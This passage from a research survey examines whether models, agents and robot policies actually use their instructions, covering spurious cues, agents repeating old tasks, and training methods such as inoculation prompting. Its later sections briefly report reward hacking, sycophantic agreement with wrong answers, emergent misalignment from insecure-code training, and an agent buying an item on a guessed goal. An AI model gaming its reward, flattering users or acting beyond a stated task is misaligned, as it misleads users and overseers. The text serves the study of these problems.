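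Fine-tuning had a larger effect but also greater drawbacks. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models and tested them on spurious correlations that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, original images | Qwen, original images | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
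| Generated images with the cue | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* interprets the gains as a general ability to ignore the dominant cue, and the losses as a sign that models need shortcuts to reach their usual performance. Alternatively, the models may have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer suggested by the cue is always wrong in the generated images. This would also explain why they did worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

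To list everything the model should ignore, a user would first have to think of it all, and few would think to write that a person's name is irrelevant. Tamkin and colleagues give an example where a prompt contains two commands for creating online storage, both for people with Japanese names and both placing the storage in Japan. For people with other names, text-davinci-002 sometimes switched to a different location, and it did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones.

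Models can also follow instructions less reliably when the list is long. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so they can often guess what a user wants. They were worst at requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average, but accuracy on the stated requirements could fall by 19% as more were added to the prompt. Most of these requirements have nothing to do with shortcuts, so the evidence is indirect, but a long list of forbidden cues could well have the same problem.

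### What a description is worth

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, propose a way to measure the value of a description. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that states what someone believes before seeing the data. They treat a description as a prior over possible tasks, with two properties. Its specificity is how little it leaves open if it is about the right task. Its reliability, p, is the probability that it is about the right task at all, since an instruction may be outdated or meant for something else. With the description, the prior is

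p × Q_desc + (1 − p) × Q₀,

where Q_desc is the distribution that the description suggests and Q₀ is the distribution without it. A description's value is the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the prediction error by the same amount.

They work this out for a simple kind of task with d hidden weights, where the output is the weighted sum of d random inputs plus noise with variance 1. Without a description, each weight has variance τ₀² around zero. A relevant description gives a guess for each weight, and the true weights have variance τ² around the guesses. Specificity is c = 1/τ², so a smaller variance means a more specific description.

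If d = 5 and τ₀² = 10, a fully reliable description with c = 100 leaves an error of d/c = 0.05. When almost nothing is known in advance, t demonstrations leave an error of d/(t − d − 1). These errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, so the description reduces error as much as about 106 demonstrations. With c = 1, the same formula gives 7 demonstrations, but the exact value is 5.9 because a variance of 10 already reflects some prior knowledge.

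If the description may be about the wrong task, the best strategy is to hedge by multiplying its guesses by p. Before any demonstrations, the error is then

[(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²] × d.

At 90% reliability, the first term contributes 0.19 × 10 × 5 = 9.5, however specific the description is.

| Reliability | Error, c = 1 | Error, c = 100 | Value, c = 1 | Value, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 0.05 | 5.9 demonstrations | about 106 demonstrations |
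| 90% | 13.6 | 9.5 | 4.1 demonstrations | 4.7 demonstrations |

Making a reliable description a hundred times more specific multiplies its value by eighteen. A one in ten chance that it describes the wrong task removes almost all of that gain. Demonstrations can restore much of it, because they provide evidence of whether the description is right. After 100 demonstrations, the specific but unreliable description is worth another 83.5. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend adding demonstrations to any instruction that might be wrong.

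Their model contains no shortcut, which probably makes descriptions look less valuable than they can be. The inputs vary independently, so enough demonstrations always reveal the weights. If two inputs always had the same value, like the bird and the background under a perfect correlation, demonstrations would reveal only the sum of their weights, however many there were. A reliable description that gave the weights separately would then be more useful than any number of such demonstrations.

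### How well language models use descriptions

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models give descriptions the right weight. A prompt lists a few numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asks for the next one. The description states that the mean of this distribution itself came from a normal distribution, for example one with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. It is as precise as 60²/10² = 36 demonstrations. If the listed numbers are 548 and 431, which average 489.5, the ideal prediction is

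(36 × 510 + 2 × 489.5) / 38 ≈ 509.

In a second version, the prompt includes a warning that the description has a 10% chance of being wrong, which was its actual error rate. The table shows how many demonstrations the description was worth to each model, measured against that model's performance without it.

| Model | Reliable, no reasoning | Reliable, with reasoning | 90% reliable, no reasoning | 90% reliable, with reasoning |
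|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |

Most models came close to the ideal predictor when they could reason, but made poor use of the same information when they couldn't. The reasoning models also responded to the precision stated in the prompt. When the researchers described the same accurate guesses as much less precise, the value fell to between 11 and 14 for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma, compared with 13.7 for the ideal predictor. In the unreliable case, a predictor that never revised the 90% figure would have scored only 0.3. The reasoning models did much better, so they must have been checking the description against the numbers.

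Reasoning was not always enough, and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, made arithmetic errors. Haiku 5.5 did well when the prompt called the description an earlier estimate with a standard error. When the description read "about 510, give or take 10", the model often repeated the guess and ignored the demonstrations. That wording doesn't define the 10 precisely, so there is no single correct answer, and most real instructions are at least as vague.

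In a final experiment, which used descriptions in words, the model sorted messages into two folders by a hidden rule. The rule depended on two of six properties, such as whether a message requested a payment or concerned travel, and there were 60 possible rules. A specific note stated how one property worked and named the other, which left two possible rules. When the prompt also contained two sorted messages, this note was equivalent to 9.9 demonstrations for Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning, compared with an ideal of 11.4.

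A broader note that names only one of the two properties leaves 20 of the 60 rules possible. Before any examples, this does not help even an ideal predictor, because exactly a quarter of those 20 rules send any given message to the first folder, the same share as among all 60. Telling a model which feature matters may therefore be useless until examples or a fuller description show how that feature determines the answer.

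## Do models trained with instructions read them?

Developers train most current language models, and many robot control systems, on examples that include an instruction, but this does not ensure that a model's output depends on the instruction. If the rest of the input reveals the task, or if every training example has the same instruction, a model can predict the right output without the instruction, so training does little to make the model use it.

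*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), a paper on robot control, derives a limit on what a model loses by ignoring the instruction. Let t be the instruction, x the rest of the input and y the output. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss without the instruction exceeds the lowest possible loss with it by

I(y; t | x) = H(t | x) − H(t | x, y) ≤ H(t | x).

H(t | x) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the rest of the input is known. Ignoring the instruction can raise the average training loss by at most this amount. If a scene comes with one instruction in 99% of the examples and another in 1%, the limit is 0.08 bits, so ignoring the instruction barely raises the loss. With ten equally common instructions, the limit is 3.3 bits. If the instruction never varies, it is zero. This limit also matters for methods such as inoculation prompting (see the next section),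 which rely on a description in the training prompts.

### Prompts that describe the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompt templates for NLI. Some describe the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"), and others describe a different task or none. They gave eight models labelled examples with each template, 16 for the largest models and 4 to 256 for the others. The table shows how many models did significantly worse with the other templates than with the proper instructions.

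| Template | Text added to the premise and hypothesis | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" | 4 of 8 |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" | 3 of 8 |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes | 0 of 8 |
| Empty | None | 7 of 8 |

Most models did worse without the added text, but an irrelevant remark worked as well as a description of the task. The choice of answer words mattered more. After training on 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small language model, was 22.2 points higher when "yes" stood for entailment than when "no" did.

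Labelled examples can reveal the task, which may explain why the descriptions mattered so little. Without examples, only T0++, which had trained on instructions for many other tasks, did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other category of prompt. Yet even T0++ scored 78% on NLI both with a proper instruction and with a prompt that asked whether the text was grammatical. A model that answered the grammar question as written would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical.

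Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with such prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this on Mechanical Turk workers. For the misleading prompts, they chose sentence pairs where the task the prompt describes and NLI have opposite answers. For example, one premise explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the hypothesis calls the female a buck. The sentences share many words, but the first does not entail the second, so the correct answer is "yes" if the prompt asks whether they share many words and "no" if the task is NLI.

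When irrelevant text replaced the instruction, people usually ignored it and did natural language inference (NLI) anyway. With a complaint about Middle English grammar as the prompt, people scored 79% and four language models scored between 67% and 83%. Doing well with an irrelevant prompt is therefore not evidence of poor reading.

People and models did respond differently to the misleading prompts. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered the question as written and so scored 0% on NLI. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, although each model saw only five sentence pairs with this question. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4's results were the closest to people's, but they varied widely.

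Examples may override an instruction for people too. In a small pilot, one student was asked whether sentences were paraphrases but received feedback based on natural language inference (NLI), and soon switched to NLI. If most people would do the same, Webson and Pavlick's results with labelled examples are weaker evidence than their results without examples that models differ from people.

### Definitions with parts removed

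Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each with a written definition, to prepare it for new tasks. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested whether the definitions matter. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one version of the experiment, they reduced each classification task's definition to a list of the possible answers and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. The model did almost as well as one given the full definitions.

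In another version, the worked examples in the training prompts had wrong answers in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, and only a slight difference with 200.

Kung and Peng found that much of the benefit of training with instructions came from learning the answer format. With one training example per task, accuracy on classification rose from 12.8% to 43%, but choosing at random from the allowed answers would have scored 42.6%. The share of responses that were allowed answers rose from 27% to 97%. With 200 training examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

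These results show that a model can do without most of a definition, but not that it ignores a full definition it is given. The model trained on shortened definitions was also tested on them, and each prompt contained two worked examples that could reveal the task. Kung and Peng also shortened the definitions for Alpaca, a model already trained on varied instructions. Its score on tasks that require written answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it had been using the definitions.

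Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, sorted the text of every definition in the same collection into eight types of content. They retrained three models with some types removed from the definitions to find out which ones matter. The table gives scores on 76 held-out tasks, based on overlap with the reference answers.

| Definition | BART, 400M | T5, 770M | T5, 3B |
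|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| No description of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| No secondary details | 39.8 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| No information about labels | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Words in random order | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Task category, domain and label list only | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |

Removing the information about labels hurt performance as much as removing the whole definition. Shuffling the words hurt the largest model more than the others, which suggests that it made more use of word order.

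The models used some explanations. On tasks whose labels had already appeared in training, deleting the list of labels made no difference, but deleting the explanation of what each label meant lowered the score by 13.2 points. A word such as "yes" means different things in different tasks, so the models needed the explanation.

Yin and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that deletes phrases from a definition when doing so does not lower the score. It removed about 60% of the text and raised the largest model's score by about 3 points, though some of the gain probably comes from choosing deletions by their effect on the score.

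All four studies concern models from 2023 or earlier, most of them much smaller than current ones.

### Training on a single instruction

Developers often fine-tune a model with one fixed instruction, so the model can fit the training data without using the instruction. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) studied how this affects responses to other wordings. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with ten new wordings of the instruction. The table shows the standard deviation of ranking quality (on a scale from 0 to 1) across these wordings.

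| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After training on a short instruction | After training on a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Fine-tuning reduced the spread by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest model, the change was not statistically reliable with either training instruction, although the difference between the two instructions was. In a test on product searches, the spread for the 8-billion-parameter model rose after fine-tuning when Choi scored its written answers, but did not rise consistently when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

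Choi calls this spread "instruction sensitivity", and a small spread is useful to people who word the same request differently. But a model that ignored its instruction completely would have a spread of zero. Because all ten wordings describe the same task, the experiment cannot distinguish such a model from one that understands them all.

### Agents that continue with the old task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, ran a test that does change the task. They fine-tuned seven open models on recorded runs from three text-based simulations: household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They stopped runs partway through and substituted a new task for which the next recorded action was wrong. For example, if the old task required a blue product and the new one a red one, selecting blue would be a mistake. They checked that the agent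 could still complete each new task.

The table shows how often three of the models repeated the old action, before training and after 20 and 800 training steps.

| Model | Chores, before | Chores, 20 steps | Chores, 800 steps | Shopping, before | Shopping, 20 steps | Shopping, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 19.5% |
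| Ministral-8B | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 22.9% |

The rate rose between steps 20 and 800 in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation. This comparison is more reliable than a comparison with the untrained models, which may produce more unreadable responses, and those count as not repeating the action.

During training, the models also came to attend less to the task description and more to the current observation. This is weaker evidence, because later words in the prompt can also carry information about the task. Training on demonstrations that restated the task before each action did not solve the problem. In one case, the model correctly restated that two phones should go in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

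Existing models may also act without any task description. Liu and colleagues replaced the description with "xxxx" and let the model ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the chores simulation, 36.7% in the science simulation and 94.6% in the shopping simulation. In the chores simulation, it acted 99.7% of the time when earlier steps suggested a particular next action, but 28.9% of the time when they left the choice open.

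Continuing can be reasonable because the earlier steps give clues about the goal, but a wrong guess can waste the user's money. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt did not state the goal, then treated the colour it had selected earlier as the user's choice and bought a curtain.

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty during fine-tuning if the recorded response becomes less dependent on the task. They compute the loss on that response twice, once with the original task and once with a similar but different one. If ρ is the second loss divided by the first, and ρ₀ is the same ratio before fine-tuning, the penalty is

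0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ).

Suppose the losses are 1.0 and 1.5 before fine-tuning and 0.20 and 0.22 after. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.1, so the penalty is about 0.09. The response has become easier to predict under both tasks, and the task now makes less difference to the loss.

The penalty raised average success on new kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The substituted tasks had to be similar to the originals. In the science simulation, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 32.3% with similar substitutes, 24.7% with random ones and 25.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. A version for reinforcement learning reduced the repetition of old actions in shopping tasks from 34.8% to 28.4%, still well above the 10.0% rate before training.

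### Robots whose cameras reveal the task

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. People often record its training data by repeating one task in one scene, so the scene predicts the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model without instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, about what choosing a task at random would give, compared with 97.4% for the model trained with instructions.

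This partial-input baseline shows that most of the tasks did not require the instruction, but not that a model trained with instructions ignores them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained with instructions, first by removing the instruction and then by giving new instructions for other tasks that were possible in the same scenes. The table shows the models' success rates.

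| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction, did the new task | New instruction, did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so difficulty may explain part of the low success, but not why the robots so often completed the old task. Removing the old task's object from one set of scenes doubled average success on the new tasks, from 20% to 40%. The results for π0 also show why testing a model without an instruction is a poor substitute for testing it with a changed one. Its success fell to 18.5% without an instruction, which suggests that it depends heavily on the words, yet it often did the old task when the instruction described a new one.

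### Changing the instruction and nothing else

A better test of whether a model uses its instruction is to change the instruction so that it requires a different output, while keeping the rest of the input fixed. The model passes if its new output is correct, as on AmbiBench, where the instruction is needed to answer. Rewording the instruction cannot replace this test. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that rewording barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, and its possible explanations include that the model generalises well and that it ignores language. Fang and colleagues' results with new instructions make the latter much more likely, at least in scenes that reveal the task.

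*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measures how much a robot relies on its instructions by giving it the wrong one and checking whether it still completes the original task. If it succeeds 98% of the time with the right instruction and 96% with the wrong one, at most (98 − 96)/98 = 2% of its success depends on the instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT, this share was 2% on LIBERO-Object, where the scene identifies the task, and 100% on LIBERO-Goal, where it does not.

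A change in behaviour does not show that a model followed a new instruction, because the new behaviour may also be wrong. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 381 runs of π0.5 after changes to the instruction or the scene. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of runs, did another task from its training data in 15%, and did what the change required, or nearly so, in only 27%. An instruction can therefore affect which memorised movement a robot performs without leading it to the right one.

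Both the agents and the robots had trained on data where the surroundings largely determined the correct action. *CAST* (2025) addresses this by adding new instructions, with matching actions, for the same camera view. Chen and colleagues instead added scenes where the same instruction requires different movements. In simulation, this and a matching change to the training procedure raised π0.5's success rate from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places. On a real robot arm, with the same number of demonstrations, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

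The added scenes must also show which movement is correct. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but kept the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

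## Can a task description used in training prevent a shortcut?

A task description in the prompt helps only while it is there. Developers would often prefer a model that learns the intended rule during training and then follows it without a description, so researchers have tried using descriptions in the training itself. Some methods train the model with a description of the intended rule, some with an instruction to use the shortcut, and some train it to follow either.

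### Two rules that fit every sum

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmbiMath, a small arithmetic dataset designed so that two rules fit every training example. Each of the 200 examples has the numbers y − 2 and y + 2 as input and y as the answer, so the answer for 13 and 17 is 15. Both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second number" give the right answer. The rules disagree on the input (17, 5), where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3.

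After plain fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first-number rule on 65.3% of such test inputs and the second-number rule on the other 34.7%. Nothing in its training indicated which rule the researchers wanted, so these figures only show which rule the model tended to follow.

The researchers then added a description to every training prompt, telling the model to use the first number and ignore the other. The description left out the arithmetic, which the model still had to learn from the examples. When tested without the description, the model split almost evenly between the two rules, following the first-number rule only 54.2% of the time. The split was also close to even when the description named the second number, at 51.6% for that rule.

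Their own method, contrastive prior steering, computes three losses for each example, all on the correct answer. L₀ uses the ordinary prompt, L₊ adds the right description, and L₋ adds a description of the wrong rule. Training minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where λ is between 0.3 and 1 and γ is 0.1. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the wrong description makes the correct answer less likely. If that probability drops from 50% to 1%, L₋ rises from 0.69 to 4.61, and with λ = 1 the total falls by 0.39. L₋ has no upper limit, so Gao and colleagues keep γ small and cap the size of each update.

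The penalty is odd because the wrong rule also gives the correct answer on every training example, so a model that followed the wrong description perfectly would still be penalised. The penalty may work by making the model less likely to use the second number to reach the answer, but this is a conjecture.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model followed the intended rule. The first number was always written in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the last two columns cover the same two rules, described differently.

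| Training method | First number | Second number | Chinese number | English number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.3 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 34.7 |
| Right description in the prompt | 54.2 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 36.8 |
| Both descriptions in one instruction | 77.9 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 84.7 |
| All three losses minimised | 60.0 | 84.2 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Contrastive prior steering | 96.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.4 |

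The fourth method differs from the fifth only in the sign of the L₋ term, so the sign accounts for the gap. Both descriptions also matter, since removing either L₊ or L₋ lowered the score for the first-number rule to about 65%, no better than plain fine-tuning. Rewording the descriptions lowered the average over the four conditions from 97.6% to between 89.9% and 95.3%. In a harder version, where 2a + 5 and 3b − 2 both gave the answer, contrastive prior steering reached 61.6%, compared with 10.5% for plain fine-tuning.

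The main comparison puts the model trained with the right description at a disadvantage, because the description was in every training prompt but was removed for the test. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues kept the description at test time. On the first-number rule, that model's score rose from 54.2% to 76.0%, and the score for contrastive prior steering rose from 96.3% to 99.5%. Averaged over all four conditions, the gap between the two methods shrank from 48 points to 22, so a large part of the apparent failure came from removing the description.

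### Diagnoses, toxic comments and HANS

Gao and colleagues also tried the method on three less artificial tasks. In the first, the model chose between five diagnoses for an invented patient. Half of the 200 training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time but added no clinical evidence. In the main test, the suggestion was always misleading. In the second task, the model classified comments that mention gender groups as toxic or non-toxic, and its score was the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes. For the third, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 MultiNLI examples and tested them on HANS.

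| Training method | Diagnosis, no suggestion | Diagnosis, misleading suggestion | Toxicity, Llama | Toxicity, Qwen | HANS conflict examples, Llama | HANS conflict examples, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.8% | 37.0% | 0.761 | 0.707 | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Right description in the prompt | 64.0% | 43.7% | 0.728 | 0.701 | 42.3% | 43.4% |
| Both descriptions in one instruction | 58.7% | 20.7% | 0.723 | 0.807 | not reported | not reported |
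| All three losses minimised | 68.1% | 40.9% | 0.833 | 0.770 | not reported | not reported |
| Contrastive prior steering | 68.2% | 45.2% | 0.864 | 0.817 | 47.5% | 50.3% |

On the misleading suggestions, contrastive prior steering gained 8.2 points over plain fine-tuning, and putting the right description in the training prompts gained 6.7. The 1.5-point difference is seven or eight of the 500 test cases. Putting both descriptions into one instruction reduced accuracy to about chance, although it had helped on AmbiMath.

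The toxicity gains are larger, but they are weak evidence about shortcuts. The main description warned against judging by gender words and also asked the model to catch every toxic comment. A ten-word description that only classed insults and attacks on people as toxic scored 0.852 with Llama, so most of the gain did not depend on mentioning gender.

For HANS, the right description warned against all three overlap rules. Contrastive prior steering raised accuracy on the conflict examples by 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen, but only to about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

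### Asking for the shortcut

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour instead of the intended one. The training answers stay the same, and developers use ordinary prompts after training. Two groups developed the idea at the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give an example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model later responds to ordinary prompts in capitals but still in English.

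The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, tested the method on a spurious correlation in their own paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a 3 or 4, and the others had a 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the cue easy to find. The test data reversed the correlation.

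One of their six inoculation prompts was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of the six recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, and even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time. As a control, the researchers replaced "ambiance" with "food" or "shoe size". These prompts did much worse, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing. The method also worked when food was the cue and the prompts did not list the topics.

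To predict which prompts would protect best, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each one made the model follow the shortcut before fine-tuning. They subtracted the model's accuracy on reviews with the reversed correlation from its accuracy on reviews with the training correlation. This difference correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after training. The calculation included neutral and irrelevant prompts, so part of that figure reflects the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant prompts. In three other settings, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

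Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In one of those settings, the training data taught a model to agree with users' solutions to maths problems, because those solutions were always correct. Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's agreement with wrong solutions, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. The method can also make a shortcut easier to trigger on purpose. When prompted to rely on ambiance, the inoculated restaurant model did so more than a normally trained one.

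### Why might naming the shortcut work?

Wichers and colleagues sketch an explanation in which training changes a model only as far as the data differ from what the model already does. With an inoculation prompt, the change in the model's behaviour under ordinary prompts is

Δ = k(T* − T),

where T* is how often the training answers follow the shortcut, T is how often the model already follows it when given the inoculation prompt, and k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

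Suppose the training answers follow the shortcut every time, and the model follows it 20% of the time under an ordinary prompt. Ordinary training can raise the rate by 80 points. If an inoculation prompt already raises it to 90%, training adds only 10 points, of which a share k carries over. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini on 32 combinations of traits and prompts, k was close to 1. As in gradient starvation, examples that a model already predicts well produce small updates. In an online discussion of the work, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project similarly conjectures that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, leaving no bad behaviour for training to reinforce.

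The same reasoning suggests why naming the intended rule in the training prompt can have little effect. If the prompt already makes the model follow the rule, training puts less pressure on it to learn to follow the rule without the prompt. Wichers and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to teach a model empathy but not playfulness. Prompts that asked for playful answers also made the answers more empathetic, and the model then failed to learn empathy.

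This explanation only partly fits the AmbiMath results. Restoring the description raised the score, so the model had tied some of what it learned to the prompt. But training with a description of the second-number rule raised use of that rule from 34.7% to 51.6% even when the description was removed, which the formula does not predict. Alternatively, the model may have ignored the description, as models can when an instruction never varies.

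Both explanations are conjectures, and the experiments differ in more than the prompt. Llama 3 could already judge the sentiment of a review before its training, whereas the AmbiMath models had to learn an invented function. A more direct test would train a model on AmbiMath with only the wrong description in the prompts, then remove that description.

### Replications and objections

The strongest objection is that a model may tie everything it learns to a fixed training prompt, whatever the prompt means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven earlier experiments with added controls. In five, an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about honey or Venus, also suppressed some of the learned traits. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait as well. In the Spanish example, a fixed inoculation prompt against Spanish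 also reduced the use of capitals. Rewording the prompt in many ways restored much of the wanted behaviour, but usually some of the unwanted behaviour too.

Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation is mostly genuine when it works well. Their seven experiments did not include the restaurant reviews, where the "shoe size" prompt, used as an irrelevant control, had already done much worse. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also supports a genuine effect. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation prompts reduced the rate of this misbehaviour from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts.

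Suppressing a shortcut does not guarantee that the intended rule replaces it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) used a rebuilt version of the maths task in which users propose wrong answers. When the inoculation prompt came after the user's message, agreement with the wrong answers fell by 20.9 points on average. But the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the wrong answer.

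The unwanted behaviour can also return under other prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studied a variant that uses an invented word in the training prompts. Prompts that were negated, or that replaced the word with English synonyms, often still triggered the behaviour, so the model had responded to more superficial features than the prompt's meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they produced an internal state similar to the model's state during training. That evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours.

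One remedy is to add examples that show the wanted behaviour alone. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) do this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with stratified inoculation prompting, which pairs these clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and keeps the inoculation prompt for the rest. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six experiments, the models showed less unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts than with plain inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted behaviour. The clean examples work much like conflict examples, and someone has to identify them correctly. Mixing in examples of the unwanted behaviour brought much of that behaviour back.

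Despite these problems, developers already use inoculation. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using it to train its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites work showing that, during reinforcement learning, inoculation only partly prevents reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its answers are scored.

### Learning to ignore features on request

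A third approach trains the model to change its answer when the instruction names a different feature. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) call this Focus Instruction Tuning in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. In their version of MultiNLI, each genre of text has an assigned label. If the label for government texts is entailment, but a pair of government sentences is a contradiction, the target answer is "contradiction" when the instruction is to ignore genre and "entailment" when it is to focus on genre. The model has to use the instruction to get both answers right, because the input is the same.

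The three models that Lamb and colleagues trained followed these instructions well, and rewording the instructions made little difference. Accuracy on genres absent from the training data stayed above 80% when the models had to ignore genre or focus on the inference task. The researchers also used BBQ, a set of questions that can lead models to answer based on social stereotypes. After training with six kinds of social bias, the models could ignore three new kinds about as well.

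Some of the comparisons favour the method. One baseline was trained on the same inputs and target answers but without the instructions, so it had no way to tell which of the conflicting answers was wanted. In the MultiNLI training data, genre carried no information about the correct label. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to follow such instructions when the shortcut does not help predict the label, which is easier than ignoring a shortcut that does. The BBQ experiment relaxed this condition, and the method still worked.

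### Descriptions for image classifiers

Ordinary image classifiers don't take text prompts, but a description can still enter their training through a language model. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of using a language model in training on Waterbirds. Explicit guidance turns a description of each class into a list of numbers and trains the image network so that similarities between images match similarities between the descriptions. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a frozen part of a language model before the final classification, without using a description.

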